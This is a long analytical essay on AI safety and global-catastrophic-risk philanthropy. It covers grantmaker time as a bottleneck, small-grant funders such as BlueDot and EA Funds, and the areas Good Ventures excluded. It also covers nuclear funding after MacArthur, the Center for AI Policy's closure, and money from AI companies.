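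The multiple of 8 also assumes that money left unspent this year is worthless, when in practice Coefficient can spend it later. Suppose a dollar in a usual grant does 2 units of good and an unspent dollar will eventually do 1. Ten hours on usual grants moves $200,000 and does 200,000 more units of good than leaving that money unspent. To add as much, the $25,000 grant has to do 8 more units per dollar than unspent money, or 9 in total, which is 4.5 times as much as a usual grant. If unspent money would eventually do as much good as a usual grant, the multiple would fall to 1, because time would no longer be the scarce resource.

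A fund with one full-time grantmaker and $4 million a year gives out about $2,700 per hour of that person's time, so a $25,000 grant that takes ten hours to assess is close to its average. That grant can be a sensible use of a small fund's time even if it would waste a Coefficient grantmaker's day and both funders rate the project equally.

Coefficient Giving's recent reforms probably widen this difference. It reported in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. When large grants take less time, staff could make more of them in the time a small grant takes, unless small grants speed up just as much.

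Still, some large funders can make small grants. Coefficient's career programme took applications all year, aimed to review them within six weeks, and planned to respond to all of them. Coefficient could evaluate individuals, but doing so took a lot of time for an organisation with so much else to do.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient has struggled to solve this by hiring. It extended the deadline for its spring 2026 hiring round because too few people had applied, and wrote that its rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned. The grantmaker behind the appeal said that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, and that some of these hires had directed a great deal of money within 18 months. But Coefficient can hire only a limited number of beginners before it needs more managers.

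Coefficient has also moved staff towards "active grantmaking": deciding what organisation should exist, finding a founder, and helping that person start. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging unsolicited proposals, and Coefficient closed a call for proposals to free up staff for it. The shortage of staff time therefore hurts unsolicited applicants both because their grants tend to be small and because their ideas weren't among those Coefficient had already decided to pursue.

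In September Coefficient still called staff time the main thing that kept it from doing more. By October, after a hiring round for the AI teams, its careers page had no open roles, but that doesn't mean the staff shortage is over.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead doubts that "evaluator hours" are the largest bottleneck in spending billions of dollars well. The lead considers the ability to notice important ideas that others underrate to be scarcer, and argues that full-time grantmakers rarely develop it because they spend so little time doing the work they fund. For this reason, the fund had relied mainly on part-time managers with other jobs in the field.

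That may be right about large sums. For small grants, though, the same writer thinks dedicated staff help a great deal, particularly with the volume of applications. Even if the best judge of an unusual idea is a researcher working in their spare time, someone still has to read all 581 applications.

### The case for first cheques

The Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, specialises in small early grants. EA Funds expects most to be below $150,000, few to be above $300,000 and none to be above about $1 million. Individuals and new organisations can apply, as can existing organisations with a new project. Most of the money will go to technical AI safety, AI governance and supporting work such as forecasting, with a small share for subjects like the possible sentience of AI systems.

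EA Funds bases its case for small grants on the money it expects from people who have grown rich on AI. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that this wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended giving. Organisations that can spend this money well would have to exist first, and most organisations start with small amounts of money. EA Funds thinks a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens.

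EA Funds also argues that the supply of founders depends partly on money. Starting an organisation usually means months of uncertain fundraising, and the alternative is often a safe job. If a good applicant could count on a quick answer and enough to live on, more people would try. This seems plausible, but EA Funds hasn't provided a measurement of how many more would.

EA Funds also takes open applications because it expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Deciding what should exist and then recruiting a founder works well for ideas a funder already has.

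By EA Funds' own account, most of the grants will achieve little, and an occasional large success has to make up for the rest. Suppose a funder makes forty grants of $25,000, spending ten hours on each. One of the projects grows into an organisation that later spends $20 million and does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Coefficient's usual grants. The extra good is equivalent to $10 million of those usual grants. A Coefficient grantmaker would have moved $8 million in the same 400 hours, so the small grants would have been a good use of even that grantmaker's time. But this holds only if the organisation wouldn't have started without the small grant, and only if about one grant in forty succeeds on that scale.

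The new Risks and Resilience Fund has had little time to build a track record. It started with about $1 million, enough for about forty grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000, and EA Funds says it could use several times as much. As of 1 November, it had one full-time employee and had published no grants. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can declined to carry over an earlier evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund because the team is new and the scope has changed. EA Funds has asked donors to judge the new fund by its quarterly reports, the first of which it plans to publish by the end of 2026.

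### Are people scarcer than money?

Coefficient Giving thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* for would-be founders calls talent the most important constraint on impact. If that is right, extra money for small grants might achieve little.

The value of making more first grants depends on where the recipients come from. If only a fixed number of people can do this work, more grants just move them around, possibly out of organisations where they were more useful. If grants bring in people who would otherwise have stayed outside the field, a shortage of people is a reason to make more grants. Souly left a cloud-computing job and Abungu came from constitutional law, so their grants are better described as bringing new people in. A grant to a researcher with two good job offers in AI safety just moves someone who is already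 in the field.

Many people seeking small grants also seem to have projects but no money. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 projects but only 33 were funded, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from it. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that accept correction, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The standard for endorsement may have been low, and some of the unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere. But Coefficient's complaint is largely about a shortage of founders for specific, ambitious organisations. Such founders can be very scarce even when many capable people could use $30,000.

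The argument for supporting junior researchers has changed more. In 2020 Gleave thought that most AI safety organisations could grow only 10–30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. More applicants would give these organisations a better choice of candidates without adding many jobs. The fund made grants to individuals partly to give talented people something to do until organisations had room for them. Gleave guessed that hiring would outgrow the supply of talent in three to seven years (about 2023 to 2027), and expected the fund to make a smaller share of its grants to individuals after that.

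Some organisations now grow much faster than that. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and BlueDot Impact went from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. These cases are probably unusual, and entry-level jobs may still be hard to get. Even so, a grant that mainly helps someone wait for a job is less valuable than it was in 2020, while a first grant to a new organisation can create some of those jobs.

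### Does independent research suit many people?

Gleave also worried that people find it hard to do great work on their own. Organisations provide structure and mentorship, so before funding long-term independent research, Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant.

Other participants in the Long-Term Future Fund session disagreed. One pointed out that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors, and that competition for entry-level jobs was so intense that failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability. Asya Bergal, another fund manager, agreed with the point about jobs. Habryka thought that much of the intellectual work suited independent researchers or very small teams, similar to those supported by academic grants. Some managers also worried about perverse incentives in established institutions, especially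 universities.

Gleave largely accepted the point about jobs, but a person can be good enough for a research organisation and still do poor work alone. The founders who managed without mentors are also a selected group, since the people who tried and failed are harder to name. Gleave was probably right about most junior researchers, except those who already have a track record or whose subject no institution covers.

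The objection applies most strongly to stipends that continue for years, which never made up most of the fund's individual grants. Gleave described many of those grants as paying for career changes or one-off projects, and expected not to renew most of them. The objection applies less to a few months of support that end in a job, as Cai's did.

Funders can also supply some of the missing structure. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* come with advice, introductions and regular check-ins, and recipients must send weekly updates on what they have produced and how their thinking has changed. They must also work on the transition full-time and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. This makes the grants similar to a loosely supervised fellowship, with less freedom than some independent researchers want.

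### Paying someone else to evaluate

BlueDot is also the best evidence that small grants don't need independent funders. In 2025, Coefficient gave it $25.6 million in general support over three years. Even if investigating that one grant had taken 500 hours, Coefficient would have moved more than $50,000 per hour of investigation. BlueDot's staff can then spend their time on grants that Coefficient would have found too small.

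BlueDot Impact's *Grants* gave these totals in late November 2026. The averages follow from them.

| Programme | Grants made | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid grants | 1,359 | $4.3M | about $3,200 |
| Career transition grants | 84 | $5.3M | about $63,000 |
| Media grants | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed grants | 19 | $1.5M | about $79,000 |

BlueDot had made only 27 grants before 2026. In under a year it has passed the number of grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years, though with about a third as much money. On 1 November it reported average decision times of 5 days for rapid grants, which have a 15-minute application form, and 12 days for career transition grants. The Transformative AI Fund gives a response time of six to eight weeks.

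BlueDot must spend very little time on each decision. Manifund estimates that BlueDot has about one full-time equivalent working on grants. At 1,500 hours a year, that person would have had around an hour for each of the roughly 1,250 grants BlueDot made between January and October, including time spent on rejections. Two BlueDot employees have the title "Talent Investor", so the figure may be closer to two hours. Both figures are far below ten hours, but even one hour would be several times too long for a Coefficient grantmaker to spend on a $3,200 grant.

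Funders can avoid some of the work of vetting applicants when they already know them. The original rules in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* limited the grants to current course participants and facilitators, and typically didn't pay for people's time. The first 77 grants came to a little over $50,000, mostly for computing costs. BlueDot then raised the ceiling to $10,000 and widened the scope, because some of its most valuable grants had paid for things other than computing. The ceiling is now $20,000, and a grant can cover living costs.

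Anyone can now apply for a rapid grant from BlueDot Impact, subject to restrictions on where it can send money. But BlueDot says in *Rapid Grants* that applicants are more likely to succeed if they belong to its courses or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. Courses are an easy way for a funder to find out who does good work, but they are less help in judging people who have never taken one, the kind of applicant open calls are supposed to find.

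Evaluators remain scarce even when a funder works through an intermediary. If BlueDot hires a person who could have directed $30 million a year in grants at Coefficient, the field still loses the work that person would have done there. Outsourcing saves money when the intermediary uses people Coefficient wouldn't have hired, or information Coefficient doesn't have. BlueDot clearly has such information from its courses.

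### What the arrangement leaves for independent funders

On 4 September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career development and transition programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support the work. The two had evaluated applications jointly since May, with Coefficient making the final decisions. Five days later, Coefficient launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of "ambitious AI safety initiatives". Pre-seed grants range from $200,000 to $2 million and usually cover 9 to 18 months of planning and testing. Individuals who haven't yet set up a legal entity can apply. Seed grants range from $2 million to $20 million, and grants for scaling up from $20 million to $200 million or more.

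Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. A $200,000 grant that takes ten hours to evaluate works out to $20,000 per hour of evaluation, which just matches the rate calculated earlier. The match is partly coincidence, since the ten hours are an assumption, but Coefficient has used the same $200,000 minimum before.

The floor is also exactly BlueDot's ceiling. Its career, media and seed grants all run from $20,000 to $200,000, and its rapid grants cover everything below. A founder could therefore test an idea on $3,000, run a pilot on $80,000 and hire a team on $2 million without leaving organisations that Coefficient funds or runs. BlueDot even offers its seed grantees introductions to Coefficient and Longview. (Coefficient isn't BlueDot's only backer. Its 2025 grant is about 36% of the $71 million that BlueDot says it has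 raised, though that leaves out whatever Coefficient paid with the handover.)

So in AI safety, a project's small size no longer shows that nobody else will fund it. The previous section's q has risen for a typical career changer or first-time founder, particularly one who has taken a BlueDot course. The Transformative AI Fund's usual range of grant sizes lies entirely within BlueDot's, and BlueDot's seed grants alone total more than the new fund's starting money.

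The Falcon Fund on Manifund mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. The GTR AI Safety Fund accepts applications from people at any career stage and aims to give initial feedback within 21 days.

Some gaps remain because BlueDot's rules differ from those of the programme it inherited. Coefficient paid for graduate study, while BlueDot generally doesn't, on the view that a degree is rarely the most direct route into the field. Souly's master's and Abungu's PhD would both have needed an exception. Coefficient's programme also supported part-time study and took applicants from any country. BlueDot's career grants require full-time work, and it can't send grants of any kind to some countries, including China, India and Russia, so students there have fewer options than before unless another funder steps in.

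Some of these funders also limit which subjects they support. Someone who wants $40,000 to start work on nuclear risk gets no help from BlueDot or the Transformative AI Fund unless the project involves AI.

The largest remaining gap may be for people BlueDot turns down. An hour's evaluation will miss some good applicants, and probably more of those with unfamiliar ideas or no connections. They can't rely on Project Tailwind, because Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission and its minimum is far more money than many of them need. A second funder with open applications gives them another chance, but if it uses the same references and prefers the same courses as BlueDot, it will mostly reject the same people.

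## Work that large funders decline for reasons other than merit

A large funder sometimes turns down work that its own staff would like to support because the law, politics, reputation or the donor's preferences rule it out. This is a scope gap if the funder would pay for the work once that obstacle was removed. If it still wouldn't, any gap comes from its judgement of the work's merit.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a large funder declined a project on its merits or because it was out of scope. The best public sign that it was out of scope is that the funder's staff recommend it to other donors. Coefficient Giving regularly makes such recommendations, and in October 2025 it was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety. A project that gets neither Good Ventures' money nor a referral may not have convinced the staff.

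### What Good Ventures left in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It wrote that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". It expected to miss significant opportunities and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

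Oliver Habryka estimated that Good Ventures granted about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. At 5% of that, the exits could have been worth up to $30 million a year across all causes. That is a lot for a small funder to replace, and not much less than everything SFF gave in 2025.

Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but one commenter in the forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* named wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds (the study of whether AI systems could matter morally). Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the discussion site LessWrong, also lost its funding. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought the policy amounted to a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions.

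Moskovitz replied that his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money, and that every new area used some of them up. He had therefore cut areas that combined low conviction with the "highest pain potential". One was insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time and still wasn't persuaded deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. Another was digital minds. He didn't think that work was bad to do, but he worried it would lead people to associate AI safety with *Terminator*, and he hoped a different funder would pay for it and explain it to the public.

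The funding gap in digital minds is therefore almost entirely a matter of scope, while the gap in insect welfare partly reflects a disagreement about merit between Moskovitz and his advisers at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz said he didn't sufficiently trust their judgement. A small funder who trusts the advisers more will see a gap in both areas, but Moskovitz had thought hard about insects and was unconvinced, which is a reason for caution.

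Some of these exclusions didn't last. On 1 October 2025 Good Ventures reopened to grants on digital minds and, case by case, to a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy (research on what shapes civilisation's long-run prospects). Other funders had covered part of the gap in the meantime. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities had replaced some of its money for digital sentience, though without long-term commitments. The Navigation Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, had agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. The Transformative AI Fund now accepts applications on digital sentience. But Lightcone still told donors in its appeal covering 2025 that most large funders were unable to support it.

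### Nuclear risk after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation left a whole field. In 2015 it had set itself the goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. As Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* recounts, the board saw significant evidence that its grantees had made a difference, but concluded that there was "no longer a line of sight" to the goal. (The association was itself a grantee.)

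MacArthur judged the work it dropped on merit, but only against one very ambitious target, the end of fissile material. A group that ran crisis talks between rival powers could be doing excellent work without bringing that target any closer. For a donor who mainly wants to prevent nuclear war, most of what MacArthur dropped fell outside its scope rather than lacked merit.

The best figures for the field come from Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*. Private donors had been giving about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur supplied about $15 million, or 32%. Longview planned to give about $10 million a year. Toma therefore expected a shortfall of $5 million once MacArthur's last grants ran out, leaving the field with $42 million. (MacArthur put its own share higher, at around 45% of philanthropic money for civil society groups, mostly in the United States.)

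The net figure doesn't show which groups would lose funding. Some of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders, and Longview's money wouldn't necessarily go to them. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible" loss of expertise, but also thought that some groups should take the chance to merge or close. The study received some funding from a fund at Founders Pledge, which later became a nuclear donor itself, so its case for new donors deserves slightly less weight.

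The $42 million figure was a forecast, and later grants only partly test it. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* dates the last grants to 2022, but grantees spent that money over several years. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, still expected the money to keep some organisations on "life support" for another year or so. The worst of the shortage may therefore not have come until 2025 or 2026.

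The nuclear consortium's $10.2 million over two years comes to $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the shortfall Toma predicted. But Carnegie and Longview were already in Toma's total, so only the other members' contributions clearly count as new. Axios names PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge among the first backers, and the Global Challenges Foundation joined later. Their individual contributions aren't public.

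Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists 20 grants, eight of which came from the consortium's call for proposals. These eight total just under $3 million and fund work such as war games on limited nuclear strikes and an estimate of China's fissile stocks. Carnegie now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. Its January round was a little over half of what MacArthur used to give in an average year, though Carnegie may make other nuclear grants in 2026.

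Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, describe the exit as part of a much longer decline. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and even its successes were hard to credit to private donors. The consortium is meant to make it easier for funders to enter the field. Carnegie passes proposals to the members, who decide for themselves which to support and can get matching money for those. A newcomer without nuclear specialists can learn from how the others assess the same applications.

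Few AI safety funders have moved into nuclear security. It wasn't one of Open Philanthropy's official areas in 2024, apparently because it looked less cost-effective on average than AI. Individual nuclear security grants could still be much better than the field's average. The Transformative AI Fund supports nuclear and biological projects only if they involve AI. EA Funds says this is because it sees fewer opportunities elsewhere and has little in-house expertise.

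Lack of expertise is a good reason for a fund with one grantmaker to decline nuclear work, but the lack of opportunities is more open to dispute. Toma thought nuclear security would still be badly neglected even if other donors replaced all of MacArthur's money. But Persbo and Seyle complain of a shortage of new ideas and new people in the field, which gives EA Funds' view some support. EA Funds may also have a higher bar than nuclear specialists do, or care less about work that reduces nuclear danger without much affecting the chance of extinction. Still, the nuclear field seems short of money in a way that AI safety no longer is.

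### Biological risk

Biosecurity, by contrast, doesn't need to replace a large funder that has left, because Coefficient is a large and fast-growing funder there. But a project that Coefficient doesn't like has few other sources of funding.

Smaller funders mostly approach the subject through AI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling about $1.16 million, all but $200,000 of it from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. Two recipients also work on biosecurity: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organisations on AI policy and biosecurity. (The fund can also support work with no connection to AI, which that list wouldn't include.)

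A plan for better air filters or protective equipment fits neither the Transformative AI Fund nor most of the new AI money. BlueDot's rapid grants could pay for a small pilot at most. Coefficient's biosecurity team is the obvious place to apply. If it says no, the applicant probably won't find out whether another specialist would have disagreed.

### Right-of-centre policy groups

In AI policy, the best-documented exclusion is of some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, explained in late 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had indicated it wasn't the right funder for them. The boundaries were fuzzy, and Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that involved talking to Republicans. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors, so this counts as a scope gap by the test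 above.

But Muehlhauser thought that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for such groups. After years of looking, his team had found only a few that it thought would do enough to reduce catastrophic risk. If he was right, a small funder offering more money to conservatives would mostly be competing with other donors to fund the same few groups.

Habryka thought Open Philanthropy hadn't met most of the people who could do this work, partly because Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged them. Either account would explain a shortage of good applicants, so the shortage can't settle the argument. Habryka also suspected that the staff's estimates were less accurate wherever the donor had strong views about reputation, because long disagreements with a main donor are damaging. That is plausible, and it would make scope harder to separate from merit, since staff who have absorbed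 a donor's preferences would sincerely rate the excluded work as weak.

Some critics went further and claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund anything even slightly right of centre, which is wrong as a description of its whole history. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* cites three immigration grants to the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian movement, and 2021 support for a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. None of this funding involved AI, and both recipients got it before Good Ventures changed its policy.

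Under the October 2025 update, Good Ventures also became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Coefficient's appeal for more funders, published the next day, still used conservative groups as its example of what Good Ventures might not support. The exclusion had therefore probably narrowed by 2026 but not disappeared. Other donors whom Coefficient advises, but doesn't name, fund some of the work that Good Ventures still excludes.

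### Think tanks wary of American money

Sometimes the grantee is reluctant to take a large funder's money, as with the European policy groups that prefer European donors. By late 2024, probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States were working on AI safety. The gap created by who the funder is persists in 2026 because it depends on how officials and journalists see foreign money.

Good evidence of think tanks refusing grants is scarce, since groups rarely disclose what they turn down. Founders Pledge gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, and gave Future Matters, in Berlin, $301,600. Both groups might want a European donor, but Founders Pledge doesn't say that either had rejected an American one. The GTR AI Safety Fund is a clearer example of a new European source, because its money comes from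 a German investor. China is a more extreme case, since some opportunities there are open only to Chinese citizens.

### Agent foundations and strict limits on AI

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. Its supporters hope a better theory will make it possible to build powerful AI that people can trust. In 2024 most of this work seems to have fallen below Open Philanthropy's funding bar. The gap therefore reflects the grantmakers' judgement of the research, and someone who wants to fill it needs a reason to think that judgement is wrong.

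Habryka offered an indirect reason to fund unusual work such as decision theory and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Open Philanthropy had once supported. He believed this work had played a major role in attracting donors such as Tallinn, McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that they would have stayed away otherwise. Even if Habryka is right that the subject attracts rich people, that does not show it will produce a useful theory.

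Agent foundations was never formally excluded, so Good Ventures' October 2025 update had no exclusion to lift, and it didn't mention the field. The Corrigibility Research Fund now supports a related subject, but its first round was very small.

Advocacy for strict limits on AI is harder to classify. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), one donor argues that superintelligent AI may well arrive before researchers know how to align it, so the most promising thing to fund is advocacy for regulation that pauses or slows development. Campaigners often suspect that large funders find this position embarrassing.

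Muehlhauser's posts suggest a different explanation. He thought that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the main obstacle was a lack of political will. But he credited most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A grantmaker who believes this could reject most public campaigns because they seem less effective, even if none of them would be embarrassing to fund. There doesn't seem to be a published rule against such grants, so it isn't clear that an exclusion existed in 2026. SFF has supported PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty against building superintelligence.

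### Lobbying, elections and tax law

Under US law, donors can deduct gifts to a charity, or 501(c)(3), but the charity can lobby only within limits and can't support candidates. An advocacy organisation, or 501(c)(4), can lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. A charity that funds too much lobbying risks losing its charitable status. Many foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching schemes therefore avoid 501(c)(4)s, although Good Ventures has made a significant grant to at least one, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

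As of 2026, foundations can't contribute to political campaigns at all, however good the candidate. Individuals have to fund campaigns with their own money, directly or through political action committees. Moskovitz did national political work of his own in 2024, and named anxiety about retribution for it as one of the burdens of his giving that money couldn't relieve.

The same rules constrain small funders. Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risks fund hasn't supported 501(c)(4)s, and the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't seem to have either. SFF has backed several, but in 2025 it told applicants that it would limit such grants. An individual who doesn't need the tax deduction is unusually well placed to fund lobbying groups, if they can tell good ones from bad ones.

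### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers and grew to ten staff. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and created a small government office that could block a release if an audit looked inadequate.

In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, enough for about a month. In 2024 donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour calls, and raising a year's salary took about an hour, while finding the person to hire took 80. Then funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had said no: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term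 Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. By June CAIP had stopped operating.

Green-Lowe argued that CAIP had achieved a lot for its size. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to strengthen draft bills. None of those bills passed, though that Congress passed very little. CAIP was also the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million proposal to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are. The endorsement cost little and concerned a biological risk that larger groups had apparently not addressed.

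The funders' replies were short. Open Philanthropy said that it respected CAIP's policy thinking and thought CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed. But it doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes", and concluded that CAIP's counterfactual impact didn't clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4)s. The bar was high because political sensitivities and the lack of a tax deduction made money for such groups scarce. Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work, but that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than Longview's donors could fund.

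The refusal therefore rested partly on legal form and partly on merit. Suppose an ordinary charity has to do 1 unit of good per dollar to get a grant and a 501(c)(4) has to do 2. If Open Philanthropy rated CAIP at 1.5, then CAIP fell into a scope gap, because work of the same quality would have earned a grant at an ordinary charity. At 0.8, it would have been declined in either legal form. Open Philanthropy gave no number, but it wrote that CAIP was good at things an ordinary charity could do, such as developing policy ideas, and weaker at the lobbying that required the special status. That suggests the drafting work might have earned support elsewhere, while Open Philanthropy declined the lobbying on its merits.

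CAIP's internal troubles support the same conclusion. It had hired too fast and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and much of the founding team left early. Co-founder Thomas Larsen left in spring 2024 after finding political change harder than expected. Green-Lowe thought funders gave too much weight to his departure.

Green-Lowe also disputed how at least one major donor measured impact, arguing that it depends on both how much good a law would do and how close it came to passing. CAIP's bills were less likely to pass than other groups' but would have done far more good if passed. This argument is fair in principle, since a 1% chance of a law worth 100 is as good as a 20% chance of a law worth 5. But CAIP could take credit only for whatever it added to that 1%, and nobody had a good way to estimate that contribution.

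The eight refusals didn't come from eight separate investigations, so they are weaker evidence than they appear, even though several came from funders with no duty to share Good Ventures' preferences. Some funders told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good opportunity, and one SFF evaluator admitted mainly deferring to people in Washington. Commenters on the appeal suggested other motives, including hostile press coverage and donors' investments in AI companies, but said they were guessing.

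No other funder would support CAIP in time to prevent its closure, but that doesn't mean its work was worth funding. Most of the funders who looked at CAIP thought other groups were better, so this probably wasn't mainly a scope gap. A better-run successor with the same aims might still face one, because 501(c)(4) money would be just as scarce.

### Does caution protect the whole field?

Large funders' caution arguably benefits everyone. Much of this work is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and the press tends to treat the movement as one thing. Journalists still describe Lightcone's event venue as an effective altruist one, for example, whether or not Open Philanthropy pays for it. In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, one commenter argued that more funders would mean less control over grants that embarrass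 everybody, citing mainly the FTX period, when money went quickly to projects that later looked bad.

How much this matters depends on who bears the cost. Moskovitz's stress and political exposure are his own, so if they are the reason he declines a grant, another donor can make it without incurring them. Public confusion between AI safety and killer robots would hurt the field regardless of who paid for the research that caused it. A small funder has to subtract that kind of cost. If a project does 5 units of good per dollar and costs other groups 2, it is worth 3, and the small funder shouldn't count the full 5 just because its own reputation is safe. (Moskovitz thought that spreading grants across funders would reduce some of these costs too.)

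Funding the areas Good Ventures left in 2024 seems to have caused little shared harm. Another commenter observed that most of the previous year's hostile coverage had been about FTX and AI risk, and Good Ventures kept funding work on AI risk. The areas it dropped had attracted little attention, though they might have attracted more later, and Moskovitz thought that doing fewer controversial things means less trouble. But caution also causes shared harm. Habryka described people becoming afraid to speak or work freely in case they lost funding, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had an unintended chilling effect.

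The argument for caution is strongest for lobbying. Failed research mostly wastes the money spent on it, whereas a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades. CAIP tried to limit the danger by working with both parties, but even a funder with no public image to protect has good reason to choose lobbyists carefully.

The chance that a competent group's donors might appear in the news doesn't justify refusing to fund it. A government relations professional who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal said that an effective effort to tie AI safety advocates to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. The commenter suggested that small donations might help. A few hundred people giving $500 each would interest a journalist much less than one billionaire, though it would take several thousand more such donors to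 cover CAIP's budget.

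## Money from AI companies and the case for funding outside them

Some AI safety groups now find it harder to decide whose money to accept than to find money. AI companies, their foundations and their staff already pay for a good deal of safety research, and may soon be able to pay for far more. But some of that research is about whether the companies' own products are dangerous and what governments should do about it. When the GTR AI Safety Fund opened, its managing director, Lisa Beckers, called for "more independent capital" to support people working on AI safety. Astralis accepts no money from AI companies.

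Lab-affiliated money means money from AI developers, their foundations, or people whose wealth is mostly shares in those developers. These sources differ a lot in how much control the company keeps over the money.

### The forms it takes

A company has the most control over its own safety team, because it hires the researchers, chooses their questions and decides what they can publish. The researchers' salaries are a business cost, so they aren't counted in totals for AI safety philanthropy.

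Companies also support outsiders with grants and computing time, alone or through joint funds. Manifund lists several recent commitments, including those from the chipmaker NVIDIA and from Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers. The largest sums by far are in Anthropic shares. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, covers the company's charitable fund and its employees' pledges. The co-founders' pledges are additional.

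| Form | Example | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Company grants | Mercor AI Safety Fund | $5M |
| Donated computing time | NVIDIA, for UK research on AI agents | valued at $250M over five years |
| Joint industry fund | Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | "$10 million+", mostly spent |
| Government fund with company backers | The Alignment Project | over £27M, partly from companies |
| Company foundation | OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | over $130M in grants, not yet itemised |
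| Company charitable fund | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | shares worth about $80B |
| Gifts from staff | Anthropic employees' pledges | about $23B, plus about $53B in matches |
| Gifts from founders | Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $112B |

The three Anthropic sums are for all causes, and charities have yet to receive most of the money.

The Frontier Model Forum's fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025, has announced no grantees in 2026, and is keeping the rest for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, which made the last grants less independent of the companies paying for them.

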